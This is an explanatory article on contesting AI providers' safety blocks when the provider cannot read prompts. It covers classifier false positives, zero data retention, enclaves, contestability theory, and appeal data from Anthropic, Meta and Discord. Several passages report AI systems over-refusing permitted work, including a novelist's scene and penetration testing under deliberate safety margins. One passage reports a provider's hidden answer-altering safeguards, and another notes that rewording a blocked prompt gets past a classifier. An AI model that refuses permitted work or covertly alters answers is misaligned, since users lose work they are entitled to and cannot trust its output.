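# Appealing AI Safety Blocks When the Provider Cannot Read the Prompt

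## How AI services block users, and when the provider cannot read the prompt

Companies that sell access to AI models run automated checks on the text users send and the text the models write back. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, do this to stop people from using their models for purposes such as cyberattacks, biological weapons, fraud and child abuse. When a check flags a user's text or the model's reply, the company may refuse the request, switch the user to a weaker model, or suspend or close the account. A *safety block* is any automated restriction of this kind imposed for suspected misuse.

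Safety blocks sometimes affect people who have done nothing wrong. Ordinarily, such a person appeals and an employee can review the conversation. But both companies also offer some business customers terms under which employees do not read their prompts (the text a user sends to the model), because many organisations with confidential data could not otherwise use the service. Automated checks wrongly block some of these customers too, and the person handling their appeal may have no conversation to review.

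### From a refused request to a closed account

The mildest block is a refusal. The model may decline a request itself, because developers train models to turn down clearly malicious ones, or a separate checking program may stop the answer before it starts or partway through. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, a help article about two of its most capable models, these checks run on every request and cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memory. Text that the user never typed can therefore trigger a block.

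In many cases Anthropic then reruns the blocked request on a weaker model and tells the user it has done so. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* repeats Anthropic's figure that this happened in under 5% of Fable 5 sessions. That figure includes both justified and mistaken switches.

On some GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI pauses requests that look risky and runs an additional automated check. The user then gets either an answer or the message "This content can't be shown". If an account sends a series of cybersecurity or biology requests that OpenAI's systems rate as potentially risky, OpenAI may temporarily apply the check to all of that account's requests, whatever the subject. OpenAI says the message does not by itself mean it has found a violation.

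Providers can also act against the whole account by issuing a warning, suspending it temporarily or closing it permanently. Anthropic warns customers of its API (the interface a company's software uses to send requests to the model) when violating behaviour across the entire account reaches certain thresholds, so one employee's prompts can count against their colleagues. OpenAI says that on its services for individuals, it usually issues warnings or blocks responses, and that bans are a rare step for egregious behaviour.

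### Which blocks a user can appeal

The broader a block is, the more formal the process for contesting it. The table lists the processes that OpenAI and Anthropic describe in their help pages.

| Block | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Refused or stopped response | Thumbs-down button; Support, if a clearly benign request keeps failing | "Send feedback" button |
| Extra checks, or a switch to a weaker model | The same; feedback does not lift the checks at once | "Send feedback" button; the user can switch back by hand |
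| Warning | Appeal link in the email, or a form | Email to the company |
| Temporary suspension, or an organisation on hold | Appeal link in the notice | "Request a review" button for the organisation |
| Closed account | Appeal link in the email, or a form | Appeal form, after logging in to the banned account |

A feedback button is much weaker than an appeal because nobody owes the user a decision. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* says the company will reverse an "enforcement action" if an appeal against it succeeds. Its examples of such actions include account limits and warnings, but not a refusal to answer an individual prompt.

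When a professional's request is blocked, the companies mostly direct them to apply for permission for future work. Claude stopped a piece of work by the security researcher Graham Helton as "violative cyber content". Helton reproduces the error message in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*. It linked to an application form for Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which loosens the cyber checks for vetted users. Anthropic approved Helton's application a few days later. Approval helps with later requests but involves no ruling on whether the original block was right.

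### Why rare misuse produces many false alarms

Most of these blocks come from a classifier, a program that scores a text for each category of misuse, such as "cyber abuse". The system acts when a score exceeds a threshold chosen by the company. Developers train the classifier on examples of harmful and harmless text, so it learns what misuse tends to look like. But whether a text is misuse often depends on facts outside the text. For example, code that breaks into a hospital's server looks much the same whether or not the hospital asked for the break-in.

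A *false positive* is a legitimate request or account that a classifier flags as misuse. Even an excellent classifier produces many of them when misuse is rare, and a made-up case shows why. Suppose a service has 100,000 accounts, of which 100 are misusing it. The classifier catches 95% of the misusers and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the honest accounts. It then flags 95 of the 100 misusers. It also flags 0.1% of the remaining 99,900 accounts, which makes about 100 honest ones. The share of flags that are correct is

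95 / (95 + 99.9) ≈ 49%.

This classifier is right about roughly 99.9% of all accounts, but if the only evidence against an account is that it was flagged, the chance of misuse is about one half.

The result depends heavily on how common misuse is. If there were 10 misusers instead of 100, the classifier would flag nine or ten of them and still flag about 100 honest accounts, so fewer than one flag in ten would be correct. Cutting the rate of wrong flags to 0.01% would leave only about 10 honest accounts among 105 flags in the original case. But the simplest way to cut that rate is to raise the threshold, which lets more misuse through.

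Those figures are calculated as if the classifier judged each account once, but it judges every request, so small error rates add up. If each legitimate request had an independent 0.1% chance of being wrongly flagged, an account that sent 1,000 of them would have a 63% chance of at least one wrong flag. A provider can guard against random errors by acting only on repeated flags, as Anthropic does with its warnings to API customers. This does little for someone whose daily work resembles misuse, because the classifier makes the same mistake every day.

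Safety blocks can affect legitimate security work. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* lists penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weak points, among the requests that may lead to a weaker model. OpenAI has also warned that its monitors may affect security professionals while it calibrates them. Anthropic's billing is weak evidence that false positives are more common in cybersecurity than in some other categories. The company charges for requests it refuses outright in biology, in model development and in attempts to copy its models because, it says, its false positive rates are lowest there. Cybersecurity, the other main category, is not on that list. Anthropic does not give the rates.

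The mistakes can affect people who do no security testing. A recruiter posting as tanwe on OpenAI's user forum, in *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, reported losing a ChatGPT account after pasting in job candidates' CVs. The CVs contained phrases such as "exploit development" because the candidates had done that work for clients. OpenAI refused the appeal with what the recruiter took to be a form letter, and after the forum post a staff member moved the matter to a support ticket. This is one side's account of one case, and no outcome is recorded, but the error it describes is what one would expect from a program that scores text.

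### Who can read the prompt afterwards

Whatever the privacy terms, the model must receive the text of a prompt to answer it, and the classifiers run on that text too. Arrangements differ in whether a person at the company can read the prompt later, with roughly four degrees of access.

In the most open arrangement, the provider keeps the content and its staff can read it. By default, OpenAI keeps logs of API use for up to 30 days, and these may include prompts, responses and classifier outputs. Anthropic asks for at least 30 days of retention on its most capable models, listed in *Covered Models*, because some misuse shows up only across many requests. When a user appeals a block under this arrangement, the reviewer opens the log.

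Under *zero data retention* (ZDR), the provider promises not to keep prompts or responses after processing a request. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) adds that company staff cannot review customer content, apart from images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material. Anthropic has a wider exception and may keep content when required by law or needed to combat misuse, so its flagged customers cannot be sure that no copy exists. Anthropic also keeps the classifier's results under ZDR, even after the text is deleted.

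A third arrangement keeps the content but encrypts it with keys that the customer controls. OpenAI has been developing this kind of storage on its own servers. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a similar option in which the data sits in the customer's own cloud account. Automated systems can still search the stored conversations for patterns. OpenAI's staff see only a *safety signal*, the limited output that a check sends to the provider in place of the content. Here, the signal consists of a category and a severity. A reviewer can read the stored conversations only if the customer allows it.

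The most closed arrangement processes content only inside an *enclave* (or trusted execution environment), a part of a server that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine. This isolation is meant to stop even the server's operator from reading what is inside. The prompt arrives encrypted, software inside the enclave decrypts it and runs the model, and the answer leaves encrypted. *OpenPcc* (2026), which presents an open design for such a service, lists Google, Apple and Anthropic among the companies with enclave designs, though Anthropic had published only a high-level overview.

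Outsiders cannot look into an enclave either, so they need another reason to trust it, which *remote attestation* provides. The hardware computes a short fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs it with a key that the manufacturer vouches for. The customer's device checks the signature and sends the prompt only if the fingerprint matches that of the software it expects. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes the more general idea of a certificate that a given output came from running a given program on a given input. Such proof shows which program ran but not whether the program is any good. A fingerprint also means little to someone who cannot inspect the software behind it, which is *OpenPcc*'s complaint about Google's closed system.

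In an *operator-blind service*, software processes the prompt but the provider's staff cannot read it. The customer's reasons for believing this depend on the type of service. With ZDR, the customer relies largely on the provider's word and contract; with customer-held keys, on who actually has the keys; and with an enclave, on the chip and the published software. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Sai Deep Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that builds this kind of infrastructure, argues that the technical versions give stronger guarantees than policy alone. Tetali also names appeals among the challenges these systems bring.

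### The hospital test

In a hypothetical case, a hospital hires a security firm to attack its network and report what it finds. The firm uses an AI service through a ZDR account because its contract forbids it to leave details of the hospital's systems with anyone else. A tester asks the model for code that exploits a known flaw in the server that stores the hospital's X-ray images. A classifier flags the request, the provider receives the signal "cyber abuse, high severity", and the firm's account is suspended in the middle of the job.

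The firm holds nearly all the relevant information, including the contract, the hospital's letter authorising the test, the list of systems it may attack and, if its software kept them, the prompts and answers. The provider has the category, the severity, the time of the request, the account and billing details and perhaps some earlier flags.

Getting approval first would have only partly helped the firm avoid this. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has a tier for penetration testing firms, but work for clients needs a separate approval, and members must by default let Anthropic retain their data. Some customers with an exemption may combine the programme with ZDR, but only for internal use, which excludes testing a client's hospital. Anthropic also warns approved members that it may still block permitted work.

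A social network holds the disputed post, so the user and the reviewer can read the same words and argue about whether they break a rule. In the hospital case, the firm appealing the decision has the only copy of the text, and the provider has only a label. OpenAI lets ZDR customers share relevant material when they appeal, and the firm could send in its log. But the provider kept no original to compare it with, and an honest firm's log could look exactly like one from which somebody had deleted the worst prompts.

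The firm may not be allowed to send the log anyway, since it describes the weak points of a hospital that never agreed to show them to an AI company. OpenAI advises approved security customers who meet a block to contact Support. It also tells them to leave out exploit targets and confidential third-party data, which make up most of a penetration tester's log, unless it specifically asks for them through an approved channel.

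## What makes a decision contestable

*Contestability* is the affected person's practical ability to challenge a decision and have it changed if it is wrong. The term comes from research on automated decisions about matters such as loans, jobs and welfare, and researchers disagree about how much it covers. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) analysed 65 submissions to an Australian government consultation on AI ethics. Some submitters valued contestability in itself and others as a means to fairness or accountability, but they agreed that its purpose is to protect individuals. *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable* (Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues, 2025) uses a wider definition that includes influence over how a system makes future decisions. The narrower meaning suits safety blocks, because a suspended customer mainly wants the suspension lifted.

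### Explanation, transparency, auditing and compensation

A person can have an explanation and no way to act on it. Moreira and colleagues call this kind of explanation "passive information". Graham Helton, for example, received an error message that named a category of misuse, but nobody had to reconsider the refusal. A reviewer can also overturn a block without knowing how the classifier reached its score, by reading the request and judging it afresh.

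Too little information can make an appeal worthless, however. *Designing for Contestation* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) describes how a school district in Houston rated teachers with a statistical model and ended some contracts based on the scores. The company behind the model treated its code and method as trade secrets. In 2017, twelve teachers and their union persuaded a court that they could not meaningfully challenge the district's decisions without that information.

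Transparency is about what outsiders can learn about the system in general. Anthropic says that it sets its classifiers to block some requests it knows are probably harmless, and that it made this "safety margin" much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. A refused user who reads this learns how the system works but gets no closer to an answer about their own request. A company could also keep every threshold secret and still reverse its mistakes on appeal.

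Auditors measure how a system performs over many cases. An audit might establish that a classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of honest accounts without reopening any of those cases. But Lyons and colleagues point out that individual appeals can miss a bias against one group of users, because the bias may be visible only across many cases.

A provider can compensate a customer without reversing its decision. If it closes an account by mistake and refunds the last month's fee, it has made up for some of the harm, but the account is still closed. If it instead restores the account a week later and pays nothing, the customer's challenge has succeeded, but any loss from that week, such as a client who left, goes uncompensated.

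Lyons and colleagues also separate contestability from *recourse*, which in computer science is a person's ability to get a different result by changing their input. A user who rewords a blocked prompt until it passes has recourse. The idea assumes that the original decision was correct, which a wrongly blocked user disputes.

### The parts of a contestable decision

Over decades, administrative law, which governs how officials make decisions about individuals, has developed procedures for challenging those decisions. Lyons and colleagues use the Australian system as their model for automated decisions. Good practice in that system is to warn a person of a likely adverse decision and let them respond. The official then notifies them of the decision and how to seek review. They can request a statement of reasons, which gives the findings of fact, the evidence for them and the reasoning. Some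 reviewers can make a fresh decision, while a court that examines only whether the process was lawful can order the official to decide again.

In *Content Moderation by AI Systems*, Fischman-Afori proposes a shorter list for automated moderation on social platforms: understandable reasons, an objective review by a human with real discretion, and a hearing. Neither list puts much weight on deadlines. Deadlines matter more in a distinction by the legal scholars Kaminski and Urban, which Hirsbrunner, Kleemann and Tahraoui take up in *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice*. A lawmaker can declare only that people have a right to contest, or can set in advance the form of notice and the deadlines for complaints and replies. If the law only declares the right, whoever runs the process decides the details, and for a safety block that is the company that imposed it.

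Together these accounts give seven parts, and an appeal can fail if any of them is missing. A person who gets no *notice* does not know there is anything to challenge, and one who gets no *reason* has to guess what to answer. *Access to the evidence* lets them check whether the reason is true, and a *chance to answer* lets them add facts the classifier did not have, such as a hospital's permission for an attack on its own network.

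The reviewer must have the power to reverse the block; having a human in the process is not enough. Sarra (2020) argues in *Put Dialectics into the Machine* that the European right to contest an automated decision is more than a right to human intervention or to a general objection. In *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, Spain's data protection authority (AEPD) suggests assessing the human's authority, competence, capacity, diligence and independence. An employee who may only confirm the classifier's decision lacks authority, however carefully they read the file.

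A *remedy* means that a successful appeal changes something. For a suspended account, it should include removing the mistaken flag as well as restoring access, or the same error may count towards the next suspension. Without a *time limit*, a provider can defeat an appeal by ignoring it. In Sarah Myers West's survey of 519 social media users, summarised by Lyons and colleagues, some of the 230 who had appealed against a moderation decision never got a reply, and some of the 245 who had not appealed said they had not expected a reply.

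Only some of these parts depend on the text of the prompt.

| Part | Does it need the prompt's content? | Who must hold the content |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | No | Nobody |
| Reason | Not to name a category; yes, to point to the passage that set off the block | The automated check while it runs; the user, to find the passage later |
| Access to the evidence | Yes, if the dispute is about what the text said or meant | The user |
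| Chance to answer | Only if the answer is about the text | The user |
| Reviewer with power to reverse | Depends on the alleged error | Whoever conducts the review, while it lasts |
| Remedy | Not to restore an account; yes, to redo a refused answer | The user, who can send the prompt again |
| Time limit | No | Nobody, though the user's copy must survive until the deadline |

No row requires the provider's staff to hold the text. In August 2026 OpenAI previewed a system along these lines, called Private Safety Processing. OpenAI's staff get only the safety signal, while the customer receives the full alert. A customer facing suspension may therefore know more about the grounds for it than OpenAI does.

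Most of this has to be in place before anything goes wrong, which is the idea behind *contestability by design*. Almada (2019) proposes it in *Human intervention in automated decision-making* because people may lack the information they need to use a right to human intervention, and because the human who intervenes may bring new biases. Almada concludes that designers must treat contestation as a requirement at every stage of a system's life. For example, if a service deletes prompts within moments and the provider did not record which version of the classifier raised a flag, a reviewer cannot work it out later.

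### The argument that privacy rules out appeal

There is a simple argument that a private AI service cannot offer a fair appeal at all:

1. A fair review of a safety block needs the content of the prompt.
2. The provider cannot see that content.
3. So no fair review is possible.

Whether the provider can see the content depends on the service. A provider that keeps a readable log, as Anthropic does by default for its most capable models, can read the content when a customer appeals. Under zero data retention, staff cannot look up the content themselves, but the customer can still share it with them.

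A reviewer can assess some kinds of error fairly without reading the prompts. Suppose a thief copies a company's API key, the secret string that identifies its software to the provider, and uses it to write malware. The classifier is right that the requests are misuse, but the company disputes who sent them, and the prompts may not settle that. Better evidence would come from records that contain no prompts: a sudden jump in use, network addresses the company has never used, and the time at which it reported and cancelled the key. A dishonest customer could also claim theft, so the reviewer would have to check that these records are consistent with each other.

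The provider may also have punished the wrong account, for example by linking two unrelated businesses that paid through the same reseller. Account and billing records can reveal this mistake. In June 2026, OpenAI reported that an issue had caused it to suspend some accounts incorrectly, and it restored them. Its notice does not describe the fault, but the company treated it as one problem affecting many users, and a provider does not normally need to read each user's conversations to fix a problem like that.

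A faulty version of a classifier is a third error of this kind. The provider can run the suspect version on harmless test prompts and compare the results with those of the previous version. In the made-up service, 100 of the 100,000 accounts are misusing it. If a bad update raised the rate of wrong flags from 0.1% to 1%, the classifier would flag about 999 honest accounts alongside the 95 real misusers, and the share of correct flags would fall from about 49% to about 9%. The provider still couldn't tell which flagged customers were honest, but it would have a strong reason to lift every suspension based only on a flag from that version, without reading any customer's prompt.

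Other errors do depend on the text, and for those the first line of the argument is much stronger. But even if a review needs the content and the provider cannot look it up, the conclusion does not follow, because the user can disclose the content, or someone other than the provider could read it, such as an outside reviewer bound by confidentiality. Disclosure, however, gives up some of the privacy the customer paid for, and the provider has to decide whether to believe a log it cannot compare with an original, though cryptographic records might ease that problem. An outside reviewer has to be someone both sides trust.

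So the argument fails as a general claim, but it holds in a narrower set of cases. If the error depends on the user's intent or the circumstances of the request, and the user has no copy of the exchange or is not allowed to show it to anyone, a reviewer cannot get the evidence they would want. Privacy terms are only part of the cause. A security firm that kept full logs may have promised its client never to share them, and a small business may never have set its software to save anything.

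A block can also take away the user's copy of the conversation. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Users Report Closures of Free API, Shared Team and Pro Accounts* (2026) relays unverified reports from November 2026 that people whose accounts OpenAI had closed could no longer reach their saved chats. *ChatGPT deactivates accounts without warning, even Pro* (2026) adds unverified complaints that OpenAI rejected appeals within minutes. These were individual and team accounts, so OpenAI may well have had the conversations. If so, the users were arguing about text that only OpenAI could read, the reverse of a ZDR customer's position. Letting suspended users download their own history would fix this with little risk to safety, since it would not let them use the model again.

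### Three hard cases

**A weaker model, without notice.** In February 2026, a subscriber to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, noticed that it had become slower and felt different. The subscriber switched on the program's logs, which showed that GPT-5.2 was answering instead of the newer GPT-5.3-Codex but gave no reason for the change (*GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?*, 2026). OpenAI said in a statement, quoted in the OpenAI forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, that cybersecurity checks were rerouting some users and that it planned to add notifications. By April, users saw a notice and could send a report through a feedback command, according to *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026).

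Until the notice arrived, the other six parts were useless to anyone who had not read the logs. A provider can announce a change of model without knowing what the prompt says, so privacy does not explain why the notice was missing. The usual objection to notice is that it helps attackers. Anthropic faced this problem in June 2026, when it apologised for hidden safeguards in Fable 5 that altered answers to users it suspected of *distillation*, which means training a rival model on another model's output. It switched to visibly passing such requests to an older model. WinBuzzer (2026) notes that visible safeguards may be easier to probe and may produce more false positives while the classifiers improve.

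Those drawbacks are real, but secrecy also does harm. Researchers complained that hidden changes could distort their evaluations, and a user who does not know about a substitution may blame the wrong model, or their own code, for a bad result. Users also cannot appeal a decision they never learn about. Both companies have moved towards disclosure. OpenAI now says that its newer account-level checks will not silently switch models in Codex.

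A novelist asks for a scene in which a character grows a dangerous bacterium in a rented garage, and the service refuses. The novelist has the prompt, owns the story and is willing to show both to anyone, so a reviewer could have the disputed text within a minute even if the provider kept nothing. But the novelist has only a feedback button, and nobody has a duty to decide whether the refusal was right.

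If the novelist does get a reviewer, the outcome may depend on what the reviewer counts as a mistake. In describing its biology safeguards, Anthropic defines a false positive as a classifier firing on content outside the scope the company has set. If the scene includes a workable method for growing the bacterium, it may fall within that scope, and the refusal is then correct by Anthropic's definition even though the novelist means no harm. If the scene includes no such method, the refusal may still be an intended result of the safety margin. In both cases the novelist is objecting to how much the company chose to block, and a reviewer who can only check whether the classifier followed the rule will dismiss that objection.

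In many of the submissions that Lyons and colleagues studied, the submitters wanted a right to contest decisions with a significant impact, and asked who would define "significant". One refused scene that the novelist can write around hardly justifies a full hearing. A specific reason and a quick second check would be enough, with audits to find out whether the margin is blocking too much fiction. The case for a proper decision becomes much stronger if the service refuses scene after scene and the book cannot go ahead.

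The suspended security firm, which was testing a hospital's network, has the most at stake of the three, and its case depends most on content. The provider can easily give notice and a reason by reporting the suspension and the category, "cyber abuse, high severity". That reason gives little detail, but the firm can probably find the request in its own logs, if it kept any.

The contract and the hospital's letter show that somebody authorised a test, but not that this particular request was part of it. To establish that, a reviewer has to compare the target in the prompt with the list of systems the firm was allowed to attack. The firm could black out the server names before sending its log, but those names tie the request to the hospital's permission. Without them, the reviewer can't tell whose systems the attack code was meant for.

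The hospital could consent to disclosure, or a reviewer it trusts could make the comparison and report only the result. Either way, the reviewer could find only that the request was consistent with authorised work. A firm with a real contract might use the same code against someone else, and the reviewer couldn't tell from the prompt or the letter. An employee with the full conversation could find about as much.

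Time matters more to the firm than to the novelist. If the test ends on Friday and the ruling comes the following week, the firm gets its account back after the work is over. A provider could reduce the damage by suspending only the cybersecurity uses it is worried about, or by restoring a less capable model during the review. If the firm's software kept no records, a faster review would not help much, because the reviewer would still have to decide whether to believe the label or the contract.

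## How appeals work where the reviewer can read the content

A social network that removes a post or closes an account normally keeps the material, so the reviewer can look at it during an appeal. Researchers have surveyed and interviewed people who appealed in such cases, and one team ran a field trial. These studies and several large errors from 2026 give a baseline for private AI services. If appeals often fail even when the reviewer can read everything, these services could not make appeals fair just by giving up their privacy promise.

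### What users say about appealing

Some of the 519 users in Sarah Myers West's survey called the appeal process "speaking into a void". *AppealMod* (Atreja, Im and colleagues, 2023) attributes this to the lack of direct contact with a human. The survey is good evidence of what appealing feels like, but it doesn't show how many of the original decisions were wrong.

In a 2020 online experiment, Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues had participants write appeals in hypothetical moderation cases to test whether a different kind of appeal would make people feel more fairly treated. Participants who had room to explain themselves defended the behaviour, added context or questioned the policy, and many asked for a human to look at the case. But the researchers found no difference in how fair participants thought the various processes were. Atreja and colleagues point out that the design was limited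 because no appeal could succeed, whatever the participant wrote. The experiment therefore tested only whether a better procedure makes people who lose feel more fairly treated. A better procedure might still correct more mistakes, which matters more to a wrongly blocked customer.

A year later, the same group asked users to design a better appeals process. *Contestability For Content Moderation* (Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) describes nine two-hour online workshops with 33 people. Three were for people of colour, three for LGBTQ+ users and three for artists, because moderation had harmed these groups before. Each workshop started from a real case. In one, Facebook took down a mother's post within 20 minutes because she had quoted the racist abuse a man shouted at her sons.

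The participants' designs had three themes. Many wanted representation, such as juries of users or an elected board. Others wanted better communication, including help with what to say and a way to reach a human moderator. The third theme was compassion towards the person affected. Participants recognized that a majority vote could go against the minority that needs protecting, and that hiring enough human moderators to talk to everyone would cost more than a platform wants to pay. The workshops are better evidence of what people want than of what would work, because the group was small and self-selected and nobody built the designs.

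Vaccaro and colleagues open with a case that shows how little a successful appeal may change. Facebook once required people to use their real names, and its automated checks kept suspending Native Americans with surnames such as Brown Eyes and Lone Hill. Many of them appealed. Lance Brown Eyes got his name back, but the same checks went on suspending other people. Facebook changed the process only after the community went to the press.

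Interviews in *'Dysfunctional' appeals and failures of algorithmic justice in Instagram and TikTok* (Are, 2024) suggest that appeals are harder for some users than for others. Are spoke to people who had lost posts or accounts, in fields such as activism, sex education and sex work, and found that transgender users and sex workers in particular struggled to get accounts back through the automated appeals. The article also describes loopholes that allow fraud and scams. It uses the metaphor of an "algorithmic cop, jury and judge", which describes a real weakness, because the program that reviews an appeal is likely to repeat the mistake if it has learned the same associations as the program that imposed the ban. The interviews can't show how often appeals succeed, since everyone interviewed had lost content or an account.

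### A field trial of a longer appeal form

The AppealMod system makes people do some work before a human reads their appeal. Atreja and colleagues built it with moderators on Reddit, where volunteers run each community and decide who to ban. They tested it for four months in 2022 in r/pics, a picture-sharing community with over 29 million members. During that time 880 banned users appealed, and the researchers randomly assigned each one to the usual process or to AppealMod.

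In the usual process, the appeal went straight to the moderators. Under AppealMod, a bot replied with a web form, and moderators could not see the appeal until the user completed the form. It asked users to copy out the reason for the ban and explain the rule in their own words. It also asked them to describe what they had done and how they might behave in future, and to choose which of five sample comments the community should allow. Users who completed the form took a median of just under five minutes.

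| | Usual process | AppealMod |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals submitted | 438 | 442 |
| Appeals the moderators saw | 438 | 131 |
| Appeals they answered | 263 | 105 |
| Appeals they granted | 48 | 42 |

A five-minute form stopped 70% of appeals, yet the moderators granted almost as many as they did without it. They also answered 80% of the appeals they saw, compared with 60% without the form. Most abusive appeals disappeared because over 90% of the people who sent them never finished the form.

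The trial was too small to rule out that AppealMod stopped some good appeals. Moderators granted 11.0% of appeals under the usual process and 9.5% under AppealMod. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a fall of about 5.5 percentage points to a rise of about 2.5. A fall of 5.5 points would mean the form had stopped half of the appeals that would otherwise have succeeded.

The researchers also found other evidence that the form deterred the right people. They trained a program on 6,543 earlier appeals, 12.9% of which moderators had granted, to predict from a user's first message whether the appeal would succeed. Users with better predicted chances were more likely to finish the form. But the predictions reflected what moderators tend to grant, and moderators weren't mainly looking for mistaken bans. One moderator said that if a banned user knew the guidelines and promised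 to follow them, "that, to me, is enough for someone to be unbanned."

This process is for second chances, so it is a poor fit for false positives. Someone who broke no rule can't usefully say what they would do differently. In a pilot, 11 of the 34 people who finished the form said, when asked, that they didn't know why the moderators had banned them, although the notice had told them. The researchers then added the copying step and let users skip the form if their notice had left out the reason, since the questions would have made no sense to them.

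### Mistaken bans in 2026

In March 2026 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, said it would let AI decide more bans and handle more of the appeals against them. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) relays a case the New York Times reported in July, in which Camille Hanson and her husband taught English through accounts with nearly a million followers. Meta flagged the accounts for deletion, citing fraud and deception. It rejected her appeal a week later and told her she could not ask for another review.

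Meta deleted accounts belonging to Athenia Rodney, who runs the community group JuneteenthNY, over alleged child exploitation material. Hackers had taken over the accounts. Rodney sent identity documents, complained to the US consumer regulator and messaged Meta employees on LinkedIn, but nothing worked until a newspaper intervened. A reviewer who read every post might still have got the case wrong, because the question was who controlled the accounts. Login records would have been better evidence. The same would be true for an AI customer whose API key had been stolen.

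In September, Jasmine Ault of Toronto lost her 20-year-old Facebook profile. According to SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026), which draws on Canadian news reports, Meta closed her appeal within minutes and barred her from appealing again. It told her only that the account "doesn't follow our rules", and she could reach chatbots but no human.

In response to the July report, Meta said that its new AI tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations, and that older tools had banned the five accounts the newspaper asked about. Even if that is right, "13% fewer" means little without the number of mistakes the humans made. The figure also covers moderation in general, so it doesn't show whether appeals catch the remaining mistakes.

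More than 60,000 people signed a petition asking Meta for explanations and human review. The group behind it also offers account-recovery services, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI误删账号、人工客服缺位* (2026), a Chinese account of the New York Times report, so it has an interest in the subject. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation, also had "due process concerns" about the company's account bans, as Bell (2026) reported in June in *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling*. Wallace (2026), in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings*, reports that the campaign of Brazil's president Lula, the American protest coalition No Kings and a Florida Senate candidate ran into restrictions that autumn, and that Meta blamed errors in its systems each time.

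In Rodney's case, outside pressure worked after the company's own channels had failed. That doesn't mean appeals at Meta never work. News reports mostly cover the failures, because someone who gets an account back after a day has no reason to call a journalist.

The chat service Discord compares the images people upload with known harmful material, and its staff are supposed to check each match before the company acts against an account. In a statement quoted by Windows Central, Discord said the system should only have paused the user's uploads during this check, but a bug made it ban the account instead. The same bug then stopped the ban from being lifted. A reviewer could therefore see that a picture of a chessboard was harmless and clear it, but the user would remain banned.

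Discord's technology chief, Stanislav Vishnevskiy, apologised in July for about 200 wrongful bans over one weekend and about 8,000 more since May. According to the apology, quoted by GMX, "grid-like images", such as chessboards and screenshots from the game Minecraft, triggered the weekend's bans, while other harmless images triggered the earlier ones. One user said the system had flagged a Minecraft screenshot as child sexual abuse material (Dellinger, 2026, *Discord Goes Ban-Happy, Suspends People for Benign Images*). Discord issued its statement after about a week of public complaints and restored all the accounts it had identified as wrongly banned.

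If the 8,000 earlier bans were spread evenly, there were more than 100 a day, at least as many as on the weekend that got the company's attention. So the volume of bans alone had not alerted anyone. The company probably noticed only when the pictures began to look alike and users who compared them in public could see the pattern. People who had appealed one at a time in May had no way of knowing that thousands of others were in the same position.

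**Google.** On November 28, 2026, a developer named Noah posted a screenshot of his disabled Google account. Sharma (2026) reports in *A Google account ban just went viral* that Noah lost the account during an identity check while trying to use Antigravity, Google's coding tool. Millions of people saw the post. A Google DeepMind employee publicly promised to fix the problem, and Noah got his account back within a day.

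Google said its systems for detecting hijacked accounts had suspended Noah's account by mistake, and that the suspension had nothing to do with his use of AI. It said that when someone misuses Antigravity or its Gemini models, it normally warns them and then disables only that service. It also said it would let more people recover suspended accounts by text message. This may help users without a public following, most of whom have only the appeal form. Noah's quick recovery is weak evidence of how well that form works.

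### What Anthropic's appeal figures mean

Individual cases can't show how often appeals succeed, so company totals are more useful. The campaign site No AI Lockout lists 1.45 million bans by Anthropic, 52,000 appeals and 1,700 reversals for July to December 2025, which match the figures on Anthropic's Transparency Hub. Anthropic (2026) reports 11.4 million bans, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 reversals for January to June 2026.

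| Period | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Bans appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Bans reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% | 0.37% |

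In the latest period, bans and appeals both grew nearly eightfold while reversals grew about 25-fold, so the success rate of appeals tripled. Anthropic gives no reason on the hub. It may have made more mistakes, or its reviewers may have become better at finding them. A single faulty batch of bans could also cause this.

Comparisons with the earliest periods also need care. In its 2025 reports for late 2024 and early 2025, Anthropic described the bans as enforcement of its Usage Policy, which sets out what people may do with Claude. By January 2026, it described them as also enforcing its terms of service and its rules on which countries it serves. Many of the newer bans may therefore have nothing to do with dangerous prompts.

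None of these percentages can be read as Anthropic's error rate. The lowest, 0.37%, would be the share of bans that were wrong only if every wrongly banned person had appealed and the reviewers had decided every case correctly. Many people don't appeal. Some have given up on getting an answer, and others may open a new account or switch to another company's model.

The 10.6% success rate has a different problem, because people who appeal are not a random sample of those who were banned. Someone who ran a thousand spam accounts is unlikely to appeal every ban, while an honest customer in the middle of a project has good reason to appeal. If the people who appealed were typical and the reviewers were always right, about 1.2 million of the 11.4 million bans would have been mistakes. If the only mistakes were the bans Anthropic reversed, there would have been 42,000. The published figures are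 consistent with either number, and the true number could be outside that range, since reviewers can reject valid appeals or restore accounts out of leniency.

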